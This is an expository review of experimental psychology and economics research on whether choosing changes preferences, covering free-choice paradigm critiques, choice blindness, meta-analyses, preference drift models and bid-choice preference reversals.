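A lasting effect of choosing would be harder to dismiss as a passing mood. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) asked people to rate holiday destinations, make hypothetical choices between them, and rate them again both immediately and two and a half to three years later. They concluded that choosing had changed preferences at both times. The study used 39 students and 80 destinations, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Our Preferences Change to Reflect the Choices We Make*.

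Participants made the control choices after the last ratings, about three years after the first ratings. Izuma and Murayama object that people may choose more or less noisily after such a gap. They add that the study reported a significant difference from the control only for the immediate ratings.

The delay also matters if tastes drift. In the bell-curve model, a drift with a variance of 0.5 before the choice lowers the spread for a tied pair from 0.40 to 0.33. A control choice made three years late would therefore correct the immediate spread by too little, and the remaining 0.07 would look like an effect of choosing.

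For the late ratings, the bias goes the other way. The late choice reflects the same drifted preferences that the late ratings measure, so the control spread is 0.65, compared with 0.40 for people who chose on the first day. This comparison could hide a real effect of up to 0.25. The study therefore provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts.

### Choosing without information

Blind choice removes the need for subtraction. In the version with children, the children reached into a stocking. Adults need a more convincing cover story, so Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, told them they were making subliminal decisions. Participants rated destinations, then chose between two that supposedly appeared on a screen too briefly to see. According to Izuma and Murayama, the flash lasted two milliseconds and contained only nonsense letter strings.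 Participants then learned which destination they had "chosen" and rated all the destinations again.

Participants' ratings of the chosen destinations rose, but their ratings of the rejected ones didn't fall. Ratings didn't change when a computer openly made the decision. Prior preferences can't explain this, since the participants had nothing to base a preference on. But the result was again significant only in a one-tailed test.

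It's also unclear what the experiment shows about ordinary decisions. A participant who believes the story thinks she has learned that she unconsciously prefers Greece to Thailand. She may then revise her opinion of Greece because, like an analyst, she treats her choice as evidence about her preferences, although here the evidence is fake. Bem's self-perception theory predicts this without assuming any discomfort about a hard decision. Steinar Holden, who had earlier tested children with stickers, objected that without a comparison between the options, the participant is hardly making a choice.

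*I Choose, Therefore I Like* applied arbitrary choice to faces. *When Flexibility Is Stable* instead asked people to decide whether to pay for the next trial before they knew which odour they would smell. They rated the odours they had paid for as more pleasant, even a week later. This design also rules out prior preference, but the participants never chose one odour over another. The result looks more like Aronson and Mills's initiations, where people value something more because they gave something up to get it.

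### Swapping what people chose

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, let people make a real choice and then misled them about what they had chosen. Forty participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each. For six of the pairs, the experimenter then handed over a photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of those six, she used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants noticed only about a third of the swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down.

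Participants later chose between the same faces again. They repeated their original choice 93 per cent of the time after a trial without a swap, but 57 per cent of the time after a swap. The figure was 44 per cent when they hadn't noticed the swap.

The card trick works because the experimenters decided which pairs to swap. If we sort the six pairs by the face the participant ended up holding, about half of the people holding the left-hand face had picked it and half had picked the other. The face they held therefore gives no information about their preferences, but it strongly predicted what they chose next. It also predicted how they rated the faces individually at the end, with a difference of 0.73 standard deviations.

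This is much larger than the effects in other corrected designs, though the comparison is a bit unfair. Johansson and colleagues calculated the figure from 240 single trials rather than from 40 people, so their tests treat six answers from the same person as independent. Preferences also moved less than the repeated choices suggest. In the final ratings after a swap, the original choice was still 0.2 of a point ahead, compared with 1.2 points after an honest trial, so on average people came to like the two faces about equally.

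Holding a photograph for several seconds might make anyone like the face more. To test this, Johansson and colleagues openly handed 20 people either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, and let them look at it for ten seconds. Holding the rejected face lowered the rate of repeated choices from 88 to 78 per cent, a drop that wasn't statistically significant. In a parallel group with secret swaps, the rate fell from 83 to 62 per cent. Exposure therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole change, although it could explain part of it.

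The experiment can't separate the effect of believing one chose a face from the effect of the effort to defend that choice out loud. Johansson and colleagues favour self-perception theory, partly because another of their studies found that people's pupils didn't widen during unnoticed swaps. Widening would be expected if people felt some conflict. The effect may also fade. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, which repeated the trick on a computer in Singapore, found no difference in ratings after two weeks.

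### Comparing options that never met

In 2012, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tried a design that needs neither deception nor a control group. Suppose a woman rates posters, giving a Monet and a Kandinsky 7, a Vermeer 9 and a Dalí 5. Asked to choose between the Vermeer and the Monet, and then between the Kandinsky and the Dalí, she will probably take the Vermeer and the Kandinsky. She has then rejected the Monet and chosen the Kandinsky without having to choose between them. If she rates the Kandinsky higher than the Monet the second time, choosing one and rejecting the other may have caused the difference.

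The experiment used 80 items and dropped any set of four in which someone didn't choose as her ratings predicted. Izuma and Murayama point out that this exclusion reintroduces the old error. A woman who takes the Vermeer over the Monet probably likes the Monet a little less than her rating suggested, and if she takes the Kandinsky over the Dalí, she probably likes the Kandinsky a little more than her rating suggested.

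In the bell-curve model, with stable preferences and the noise levels from the earlier examples, the Kandinsky comes out 0.14 ahead of the Monet when the gap in each choice is two points. It comes out 0.25 ahead when the gap is one point, and 0.40 ahead, as much as after a direct choice, when all four posters have the same rating. The actual results also generally showed a smaller effect for larger gaps.

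The researchers avoided this problem in a second analysis. They kept every set and counted the Monet as rejected and the Kandinsky as chosen, whichever the person chose. The sets in which people chose unexpectedly then cancel out the bias from the rest, so if preferences were stable, the average would be zero. The effect was still significant.

Izuma and Murayama accept this as evidence that choosing changes preferences, but it doesn't show by how much, because some of the posters counted as rejected were really chosen. The woman also saw the Monet next to something better and the Kandinsky next to something worse, which could change how they look to her even if nobody asked her to choose. A group that looked at the same pairs without choosing would show whether it does.

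### Pairs that don't depend on the first ranking

Selinger and Tapp propose to keep the ordinary free-choice experiment but pair objects only in ways that give an expected spread of zero if preferences are stable. The experimenter can pick the same two objects for everyone in advance, draw a random pair of ranks for each person, or assign each possible pair of ranks to one person. With 15 objects there are 105 pairs, so the last version needs 105 people.

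The attraction is that nobody has to be in a control group. If an experimenter with a fixed number of participants uses half of them as controls, each average comes from half as many people, and she has to subtract one noisy average from another. Together these double the standard error, so she would need four times as many participants to recover the lost precision.

But random pairs also waste participants. Only 27 of the 105 pairs are within two ranks of each other, so most participants would make easy choices, which dissonance theory doesn't predict will change anything. In Selinger and Tapp's simulations, either design could perform better, depending on how quickly they assumed the effect of choosing disappears as the gap in rank widens.

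Picking two objects in advance could solve this. A small pilot group ranks everything, and the experimenter finds two objects, say a toaster and a hairdryer, that most people rank near the middle. The main experiment then uses these two objects with new participants. This only works if tastes are similar enough that most of the new participants would also rank the two objects close together. Tastes in paintings may vary too much for that.

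### What if choosing makes people think harder?

Selinger and Tapp also found a flaw in both their own designs and the rate-rate-choose control. Choosing between a toaster and a hairdryer may make someone think about them more carefully than she did when she ranked all 15 objects. Her second ranking would then reflect her preferences more accurately, even though they hadn't changed.

Noise in a ranking pushes objects towards the middle, because the best object can only fall and the worst can only rise. A more careful second ranking therefore moves objects that really differ in value further apart. Since people mostly choose what they prefer, this counts as positive spread. The control group hasn't chosen yet and gives its second ranking as carelessly as its first, so subtracting its spread doesn't remove the spread caused by more careful ranking.

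In the extreme case, the first ranking is completely random and everything after the choice is perfectly accurate. With 15 objects, the measured effect is then 5.33 ranks, although nobody's preferences have changed. That figure is the average distance between two objects picked at random from the true ranking.

Selinger and Tapp then tried a milder version with their coin-tossing simulated people. The probability of heads fell from 0.9 to 0.5 once the simulated people had thought about the choice, so the average number of swaps fell from nine to one. The design with a control group produced a false effect of 0.01 ranks, compared with 0.14 for the design that uses every pair of ranks.

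The difference makes sense because Chen and Risen's pair sits close together in the middle of the ranking, where noise hardly compresses the gap, while the full set of pairs includes the top and bottom, where noise compresses it more. Neither number is large compared with the 1.00 rank that separated the two groups in Chen and Risen's second study. If thinking harder works as it does in this simulation, it is a reason to prefer the control group over random pairs, but it doesn't explain the results that control groups have produced.

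It should matter even less for numerical ratings. If rating noise averages zero, reducing it makes second ratings less scattered without changing their average, so the expected spread stays the same. The exception is near the ends of the scale, where ratings behave more like ranks.

### Remembering the choice

Memory is harder to deal with. A woman who remembers taking the Monet may rank it higher the second time to keep her answers consistent. Selinger and Tapp note that this produces a positive result in the design with a control group and in the two designs that use all pairs of ranks or random pairs. Their first design, with two objects picked in advance, is open to the same criticism.

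To see how large this could be, suppose the passing impulse that tipped her choice persists and enters her second rating in full. For a tied pair in the bell-curve model, the spread then doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. If the second ratings in a rate-rate-choose control don't influence the choices that follow, the control would remove the original 0.40, but the other 0.40 would still be attributed to choosing.

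Whether that is a mistake depends on what we want to know. Her old reasons for liking the Monet haven't changed, and she may not have felt any dissonance. Selinger and Tapp think this makes her case too special to count as the attitude change these experiments test for. But if she then bids more for the Monet and picks it again next week, an economist would have trouble distinguishing this from a new preference.

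In *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*, Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014) present evidence linking the effect to memory for particular events, which would include the act of choosing. The real bids for snacks suggest that a wish to look consistent isn't the whole explanation, because a student who raised her bid just to match her earlier choice risked overpaying. The stakes were small, though, and some people may be willing to pay 40 cents to stay consistent with their earlier choices.

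### A test with money at stake

Economists criticize this literature because most of the choices are hypothetical, the outcome is usually a rating instead of another choice, and many of the designs rely on lying to people. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) tried to fix all three problems at once. They preregistered their hypothesis, analysis and exclusions, and the journal evaluated the plan before they collected any data.

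They were looking for what they call the mere choice effect, in which choosing something makes it more attractive even when the choice carries no information. The options were lotteries. One, called the target here, paid £4.70 with a probability of 32 per cent and £1.50 otherwise.

In the first stage, half of the participants chose between the target and a slightly worse copy, for instance one with a 27 per cent chance of £4.70. The other half chose between the target and a slightly better copy, with a 37 per cent chance. Anyone who likes money takes the target over the worse copy and rejects it for the better one. So the experimenters could decide at random who would choose the target and who would reject it, without deceiving anyone or learning anything about attitudes to risk.

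In the second stage, everyone chose between the target and a new lottery that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as a 38 per cent chance of £3.70 and otherwise £1.70. Each person completed both stages for eight targets, and the experimenters played out one of that person's 16 chosen lotteries for real money. If choosing makes things more attractive, people who had chosen a target in the first stage should choose it more often in the second than people who had rejected it.

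People who had earlier chosen the targets did not take them significantly more often than people who had rejected them. Out of eight choices, the two groups took the targets an average of 6.05 and 6.02 times (p = 0.37, one-tailed). A third group, who had never seen the targets before, took them 6.06 times, so familiarity made no difference either.

As a share of choices, the effect was 0.4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −3 to 4 points. Based on how much individuals differed, an effect of 0.26 standard deviations would have been about 5 points, which is outside that interval.

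Alós-Ferrer and Granic excluded 132 of 718 participants who had chosen an obviously worse lottery at least once. Excluding people because of their choices was the flaw in Brehm's analysis, but it seems harmless here. Mistakes were about equally common in both groups, at 4.7 and 5.4 per cent of choices, and are a poor guide to which of the later lotteries someone would like. With the excluded participants included, the effect was −0.5 points. The exclusions left 586 people instead of the planned 650, which slightly reduced the test's power.

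Four of the eight targets were so much better than their competitors that about 92 per cent of people in either group took them, which left little room for an increase. In the four harder pairs, people took the target 60 per cent of the time after choosing it and 58 per cent after rejecting it. This difference isn't significant, but these pairs provide most of the information about an effect, so the experiment is less decisive than its size suggests.

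The first choice may also have given people little reason to change their preferences. A person who chooses a 32 per cent chance of £4.70 over a 27 per cent chance of the same amount has nothing to regret or justify, and she learns nothing about her taste for risk. Dissonance theory wouldn't predict an effect here, and a sensible version of self-perception theory probably wouldn't either. The result still counts against the idea that picking something automatically makes us like it more. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that the effect might require a trade-off, and that testing this with economic choices would need a new design.

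### What the studies show together

Since most of these experiments are small, the best estimate comes from pooling them. Effects are usually measured in Cohen's d, which expresses them in standard deviations. Izuma and Murayama pooled the four studies that they thought had dealt with the critique properly by 2013. These were Chen and Risen's two studies, the brain-imaging study that used an earlier version of the snack design, and the study of blind choices between destinations.

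Izuma and colleagues ran the brain-imaging study, and Voigt and colleagues later used a similar design and similar items in their snack experiment.

The pooled effect was 0.26, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 ordinary free-choice experiments had found 0.61, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.66. Izuma and Murayama concluded that choosing does change preferences, but that the old experiments had greatly overestimated the effect. Their own estimate rests on only four studies, and to calculate the effect for one of them they had to borrow a correlation from another study.

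In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled far more data, from 43 studies with 2,191 participants. All the studies corrected in some way for the information in the choice. The effect was 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49. They checked for publication bias with several methods, including a Bayesian one, and found no evidence that it explained the result.

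The two estimates are compatible, since 0.40 lies inside the wide interval around 0.26. The larger analysis makes it very hard to argue that choosing has no effect. But pooling averages out only the errors that differ between studies. If people in most of the 43 studies remembered what they had chosen and rated accordingly, memory accounts for part of the 0.40. Checks for publication bias can also fail to detect it, especially when studies are small, and these averaged about 51 people each.

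For close choices, such as those between snacks, posters or holidays, a reasonable estimate is therefore 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, roughly half to two-thirds of the uncorrected figure. If spreads follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that someone who has made the choice will show a larger spread than someone who hasn't about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if choosing had no effect. For a choice with an obvious right answer, such as between a lottery and a slightly worse copy of it, the best estimate is close to zero.

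## Do preferences themselves move between one choice and the next?

A rate-rate-choose control works only if people's true preferences stay the same throughout the session, apart from any effect of choosing, and they may not. Someone who wants a salty snack at noon may want a sweet one an hour later, and the woman with the posters may not have worked out how much she likes the Monet until someone asked her to choose.

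Drift can make the control remove too little, as with the holiday destinations that people rated years apart. If the difference in her liking for two equally rated posters drifts with a variance of 0.5 between consecutive steps, the expected spread in the bell-curve model is 0.65 when she chooses after the first rating but before the second, and 0.56 when she chooses after both, even though choosing has no effect on her.

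### Chen and Risen's test

Chen and Risen tried to rule out the extreme case, in which rankings are perfect and preferences merely drift. If the second ranking is perfect, the first shouldn't help predict the choice once the second is known, so they checked whether it did. In their control group, 28 of the 36 students whose choice matched their second ranking took the print they had ranked 7th the first time, compared with only one of the four whose choice went against it.

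The result would be almost the same if the first ranking added nothing to the second as a predictor of choice, because 31 of the 40 students favoured the same print in both rankings. If everyone follows the second ranking nine times out of ten, regardless of the first, about 78 per cent of those who follow it will take the print they ranked 7th the first time, compared with about 23 per cent of those who don't. The actual figures were 78 and 25 per cent.

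Four cases can't support much of a conclusion anyway. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives a p-value of .056 instead of the .025 that Chen and Risen reported. If one of the three students who went against both rankings had followed them, Fisher's test would have given .15.

When the two rankings conflicted, one student in nine went against the second, compared with three in 31 when the rankings agreed. This is the better comparison, but it is no more conclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the one in nine runs from under 1 to 48 per cent, so the data are compatible with a large difference or none.

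Even a large difference wouldn't prove that the rankings were noisy. With fixed preferences, the usual noise levels and an initial gap of one point, people in the bell-curve model go against their second rating 53 per cent of the time when the two ratings conflict and 22 per cent when they agree. If the ratings are perfect but preferences drift with a variance of 1, the figures are 27 and 11 per cent. Drift also produces a difference because people whose ratings conflict usually have a narrow second gap, which is easy to overturn. A proper test would have to account for the size of the second gap as well as its direction, and would need far more people.

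Whether a change in preference counts as noise or drift also depends on how often the experimenter measures it. A mood that lasts ten minutes is drift if the experimenter asks every minute, but noise if they ask once a day. If choices reflect both passing moods and a lasting preference, an older ranking can improve a prediction even when every ranking is free of measurement error, because it helps show what the person usually likes.

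### Asking the same question twice

Repeated choices give a better test. If a preference is fixed and each choice has fresh noise, two answers to the same question should agree equally often whether five other questions separate them or 150. If the preference drifts, they should agree less often as the gap grows. For random pairs in the bell-curve model,

P(same choice twice) = 1/2 + arcsin(R × c)/π

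As before, R is the share of the variation in leanings that comes from real differences in liking, and c is the correlation between people's true preferences on the two occasions. When R is 0.79, people repeat their choice 79 per cent of the time if their preferences haven't changed (c = 1), and 63 per cent of the time if c has fallen to 0.5.

In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to existing data from 30 people. The participants first said how much they would pay, from nothing to $3, for each of 60 familiar snacks. Then, in a brain scanner, they made 210 choices between pairs of snacks, knowing they would get to eat one of the snacks they chose. Each snack came up seven times, and 60 of the pairs appeared twice.

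In a study of 30 people, participants chose the snack they had priced higher only 64 per cent of the time. For 26 of them, their other choices predicted a given choice better than their stated prices did. Participants were also more likely to repeat a choice if they saw the same pair again soon (p < .0001), which shouldn't happen if values are fixed and the noise in each choice is independent.

The decline could have other causes. People may remember what they chose a few minutes ago and repeat it. Long gaps also separate early choices from late ones, so people who choose more carelessly at the start or end of a session will seem to drift. The statistical model allowed for the difference between the stated prices, but not for how far into the session each choice came. *Perceptual decisions are biased toward relevant prior choices* describes a similar bias in judgements of what people see,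 which involve no preference. Zylberberg and colleagues acknowledge this similarity.

### How far do the values move?

To estimate the size of the change, Zylberberg and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Reval. It starts with the stated prices. After each choice, it adds a fixed amount to the value of the chosen snack, subtracts the same amount from the rejected one, and uses the new values to predict later choices. The best-fitting amount averaged 18 cents, so each choice raised the chosen snack's value by 36 cents relative to the rejected one's. When the researchers simulated people who chose according to their stated prices plus random noise, the best-fitting amount was close to zero.

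The 18 cents doesn't show that choosing changes preferences, because people may have misstated their values at the start. Suppose a man says he would pay $1 for pretzels that are really worth $2 to him. He will keep choosing them, Reval will keep raising the value it assigns them, and its predictions will improve, although he has liked pretzels equally all along. Reading this as a change in preference repeats the error in Brehm's experiment. The simulation doesn't rule out this explanation, because the simulated people had stated their true values.

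Zylberberg and colleagues tested whether preferences move between choices by running Reval backwards, from the last choice to the first. If values are fixed, even at amounts that differ from the stated prices, the order of the choices shouldn't matter. Reval fitted the choices better in the original order (p < .0001). This is good evidence against fixed values, as long as people chose equally carefully throughout the session.

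The same test worked in a second set of data but failed in a third, in which people alternated between picking the snack they liked more and the one they liked less. Zylberberg and colleagues suspect the alternation caused the failure.

Reval still did better than the stated prices when it was run backwards, so part of its success may come from correcting prices that were wrong from the start. Zylberberg and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

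The values could also change even if choosing has no effect on them. Zylberberg and colleagues built a second model in which a person repeatedly samples how appealing each snack seems, and chooses once the evidence for one is strong enough. Most such models treat the samples as independent, but in this one each sample resembles the last, and when a snack appears again, sampling resumes where it stopped. For example, a man who has just been thinking about salt is still inclined towards salty snacks when the pretzels come back.

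In this model, choosing a snack doesn't make people like it more. Yet when Zylberberg and colleagues ran Reval on choices simulated from the model, it found a positive shift for every participant, and again did better with the choices in their original order. We can therefore use the order of the choices as evidence against fixed values, but not to determine whether choosing changed them.

The changing values also seemed to predict activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region associated with value, better than the stated prices alone. In eLife's first published assessment, the reviewers and editors described the evidence for changing values as solid, but wanted a fuller account of the brain scans before accepting that Reval reveals valuation in the brain better than the usual method. After a revision, the journal upgraded its rating of the evidence to "convincing".

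### Working out a value while deciding

Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, propose that people often have only a rough idea of how much they value an option. When two options seem close, people think harder, notice things they had overlooked, and choose once they are confident enough. In their account, liking changes before the choice and helps to produce it, whereas in dissonance theory it changes afterwards and makes people feel better about the choice.

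They tested this with 123 people and 108 sweet snacks. Participants rated every snack twice and said how sure they were of each rating and how confident they were in each choice. The spread averaged 5.0 points for the 65 people who made their choices after the first rating and before the second, and 2.6 for the 58 who chose after both ratings.

In the group that chose between the ratings, the spread was larger when people had been unsure of their first ratings, and also when they felt confident about their choice. Lee and Daunizeau argue that dissonance theory predicts the opposite in both cases, because an uneasy choice should leave more discomfort to resolve.

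Fixed preferences and noisy ratings would also produce both patterns. Ratings that people are unsure of are probably noisier, so the choice provides more information that the ratings lack. Confident choices probably involve larger true differences, which tend to appear in the second ratings even if noise obscured them in the first.

That makes the control group essential, but the comparison with it provides weak evidence. The link between confidence and spread was only just significantly stronger in the group that made its choices between the two ratings (p = .049). For certainty about the ratings, the difference between the groups wasn't significant (p = .096). The group that chose between the two ratings also became surer of its ratings the second time, but not significantly more than the control group did.

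Response times don't help much. If thinking for longer changes people's values more, slow choices should have a larger spread, but Lee and Daunizeau found a slightly smaller one (a correlation of −0.12). They explain that this could still fit their theory if people demand less evidence the longer they deliberate, because the slowest choices would then be those in which the two values stayed close together. Fixed preferences would also produce a negative correlation, because a large hidden difference leads to both a quick choice and a large spread.

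In the eLife study, Reval's values predicted response times better than the stated prices did, although the algorithm hadn't used response times. This suggests that its values were closer to what people wanted when they chose. But any better estimate of someone's preferences will also better predict which choices they find hard, whether or not those preferences have changed.

Lee and Daunizeau's other argument comes from the blind-choice experiment with holiday destinations. They put its effect at about 0.07, compared with 0.38 after ordinary choices and 0.11 in a control condition from related studies. Subtracting the control from the ordinary effect leaves 0.27, so on these figures a choice that people couldn't think about had only about a quarter of the effect of an ordinary one. But people may feel less responsible for a choice they believe was subliminal, so dissonance theory could also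 explain a small effect.

Some evidence suggests that preferences change after a choice is made. In a few experiments, brain stimulation after people had chosen reduced the change in their preferences. Lee and Daunizeau reply that the stimulation could have disturbed values that people had already revised while deciding.

### Ratings taken during the choice

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tried to observe the change as it happened. They recruited 178 people online to rate 100 snacks from 1 to 100, choose one snack from each of 50 pairs that were fairly close in value, and rate the snacks again. One group made each choice by rating the two snacks side by side. Another did this and then clicked on the one they preferred. A third group just chose.

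The ratings had already moved apart before people reported a choice, and they moved further apart when people chose quickly and confidently. Part of the difference had disappeared by the final ratings. Lee and Holyoak conclude that people exaggerate the difference while deciding, which makes the decision easier, and that some of the exaggeration fades afterwards.

Noise alone can produce the same rise and fall. If the snack rated higher side by side counts as the chosen one, errors in those ratings help determine which snack that is, and the gap then shrinks in the next ratings through regression to the mean. In the bell-curve model, where preferences never change, the spread for tied pairs is 0.98 in the side-by-side ratings and 0.33 in the final ones.

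Lee and Holyoak report that they checked for a statistical artefact and that it can't explain their data. The case for deliberation depends on that check, because all three groups chose before the final ratings, so none of them could serve as a rate-rate-choose control. The timing shows that people's ratings can separate before they report a choice, but it doesn't show that they were still undecided, since they may have decided before making the first rating.

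### Learning from one's own choices

People may also revise their preferences after choosing, as Bem's self-perception theory holds. Hornsby and Love (2020) model this idea in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*. Each option is a point in a space of attributes, such as the bitterness of a beer and the colour of its label. A person's preference is an ideal point in the same space, and she tends to choose whatever is closest to it. After each choice, the ideal point moves to make that choice more likely next time. She also pays more attention to the attributes that set the chosen option apart.

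Hornsby and Love simulated someone who began with no strong preference and made 10,000 choices between two kinds of option. The first few choices were largely accidental, but each increased the chance of choosing the same kind again, and the simulated person ended up with a strong preference for one kind.

In this model, an unexpected choice moves the preference further than an expected one. An analyst's estimate of a fixed preference also shifts more after a reversal than after a choice that agrees with the ratings. So a larger spread after reversals doesn't show whether the person's preference changed as she learned about herself or only our estimate of it changed.

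Runs of identical choices are ambiguous for a similar reason. Hornsby and Love cite a study of 283,000 British consumers, who became more likely to repeat a purchase the more often they had already repeated it. The same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change. Suppose half of all shoppers always have a 90 per cent chance of buying a certain brand, and the other half always have a 50 per cent chance. Among people who bought it last time, 76 per cent will buy it again. Among those who bought it the last five times, 88 per cent will, because fewer of them come from the less keen half.

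Unlike a model with fixed preferences, this model predicts that a choice also changes preferences for attributes that played no part in it. In one of Hornsby and Love's experiments, people designed a toy robot and then preferred patterns they had never seen before if those patterns turned out to be on its back. In another, people chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. They then became more likely to agree with a political view that their chosen candidate later revealed, whether it was traditionally left-wing or right-wing.

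Choosing a cat lover probably doesn't reveal an existing opinion on abortion, especially since the effect works in both political directions. But a voter who likes cats may like a cat lover and take his opinions more seriously even without voting for him. To isolate the effect of choosing, the experimenters would need a group that learned the same facts about the candidates and heard the same political view, but didn't vote.

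### What would tell the explanations apart?

Each explanation predicts at least one result that the others, taken alone, do not.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Fixed preferences and fresh noise | Two answers agree equally often however long the gap between them and whatever the person did in it |
| Random drift | Answers agree less as time passes, even about options the person hasn't thought about since |
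| Values worked out while deciding | Weighing up two options makes the next ratings better at predicting later choices, even if the experimenter cancels the choice |
| Change caused by having chosen | Later answers move towards whatever the person believes she chose, even if the experimenter secretly decided it |

The repeated snack choices count against the first prediction. The swapped photographs of faces support the last one, though participants also had to explain aloud the choice attributed to them. The middle two are harder to assess. Each snack in the eLife study kept reappearing in other pairs, so the results can't show whether preferences would have drifted without the extra thought. In both experiments on deliberation, the people who weighed up a pair also went on to choose.

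An experimenter could test all four by having everyone rate the options once, then randomly splitting them into four groups. One group would do something unrelated, another would compare two options until the experimenter interrupted them, a third would choose normally, and the last would choose blind, with the experimenter secretly assigning the result. Everyone would rate the options again after the same delay, and then choose. Varying the delay in the first group would measure drift. The interruption would be the hard part, because some people will already have made up their minds by then.

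## How should ratings and choices that disagree be combined?

When the same people's ratings and choices disagree, an analyst often can't run a new experiment but still needs one estimate of what those people prefer. Economists and psychologists have argued about this problem for half a century, mostly using gambles.

### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each pair and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.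 A price is a rating in money, so people who prefer the safer bet should also ask more for it.

The students chose the safer bet 51 per cent of the time but put the higher price on it only 12 per cent of the time. With buying prices instead of selling prices, the figures were 53 and 39 per cent. Among 14 students who played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel, they were 57 and 30 per cent. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it downward. When people choose between bets, they have no such starting point, so the size of the prize matters less.

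The economists David Grether and Charles Plott introduced the finding to economics in 1979. According to Collins and James (2015), it persisted when Grether and Plott changed the method. A later experiment reduced the disagreement, but by having people trade in markets instead of making individual judgements. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino. Li and Loomes (2022), in *Revisiting the diagnosis of intertemporal preference reversals*, found it for payments at different dates.

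### Could stable preferences produce this?

The share of people who favor a bet can differ between choosing and pricing even if nobody's preference changed between the two tasks. Suppose 100 people all slightly prefer the safer bet. If pricing is noisier than choosing, perhaps 80 of them will choose it and only 60 will price it higher.

Both of those shares are above half, whereas the students' shares were on opposite sides of it. But people also differ in what they prefer and in how accurately they answer. Here are 100 people in two groups, whose preferences are the same in both tasks:

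| True preference | People | Choose the safer bet | Price the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Riskier bet | 88 | 39 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 51 | 12 |

The first group chooses perfectly, but its prices are no better than chance. The second group prices accurately but chooses only slightly better than chance. Together they reproduce the first experiment's two shares and how often a choice agreed with the same person's prices (54 per cent of the time).

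The example depends on the two groups making different kinds of errors. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered and rejected a simpler model in which everyone has the same error rate for choices and the same error rate for prices. That model does not fit their figures. Students chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when they priced it higher and 48 per cent of the time when they priced it lower. To match that difference and the 12 per cent, the model can predict that people choose the safer bet at most 40 per cent of the time. The prices imply that most people prefer the riskier bet, so only near-random choices could raise that share to 51 per cent, and near-random choices would hardly be related to the prices.

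The two-group explanation is also open to doubt because it requires most of the second group's choices to be close to guesses. The students reported fairly strong preferences when they chose, and these were just as strong for choices that their prices later contradicted.

The second experiment gives better evidence, because its 49 pairs varied in how much people could win or lose. The difference in possible losses strongly predicted which bet people chose (a correlation of 0.82) but not how they priced the bets. The ratio of possible winnings predicted which bet people priced higher (0.55) but not which they chose (−0.03). Noise would weaken both relationships in both tasks, but it wouldn't normally remove one from the prices and the other from the choices, so people probably did weigh winnings and losses differently in the two tasks.

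### Which shares would rule out stable preferences?

In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) worked out which pairs of shares are possible when preferences are stable. In their basic model, each person values a given lottery exactly as much as some sum of money. When asked to value the lottery, she reports that sum plus an error. When offered a fixed amount instead of the lottery, she takes the amount if it exceeds the same sum plus a different error.

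If the errors only have to average zero, any pair of shares is possible. O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore add assumptions one at a time. The first is that errors are symmetric, meaning an error of a given size is as likely to be too high as too low. Each person then has at least a 50 per cent chance of answering in line with her preference in either task. The second is that errors are unrelated to preferences, which excludes the two groups in the example. The third is that preferences are symmetric around the population's average. The population then behaves like one person with the average preference, so both shares must be above half or both below it.

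They compared these limits with two sets of data. One contains 323 earlier experiments, nearly all from the literature that Lichtenstein and Slovic started. The other contains 424 experiments in which the same people gave both a valuation and a choice.

| Assumptions, besides stable preferences | Possible shares | Earlier experiments outside the limits (significantly so) | Experiments with both measures from the same people outside the limits (significantly so) |
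|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric errors | No more than 50 points apart | 11% (3%) | 1% (0%) |
| Also unrelated to preferences | About two-thirds of all possible pairs | 16% (9%) | 4% (0.5%) |
| Also symmetric preferences | Both above half or both below it | 45% (20%) | 23% (12%) |

The usual test checks whether the two shares are equal. It rejects stable preferences in 67 per cent of the earlier experiments and 55 per cent of the others. However, stable preferences imply equal shares only if the errors in the two tasks follow the same distribution, or if the amount on offer matches the population's average preference.

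Most experiments also replicate Lichtenstein and Slovic's finding that people choose the safer option more often than their valuations imply. This was true of 72 per cent of the earlier experiments and 80 per cent of the others. Noisier choices could explain much of it. Noise pulls the share of people choosing each option towards 50 per cent, and in about 70 per cent of the observations with both measures, the riskier option was better, on the terms offered, for someone with the average valuation. If most people prefer the riskier option but choose carelessly, too many of them will choose the safer one.

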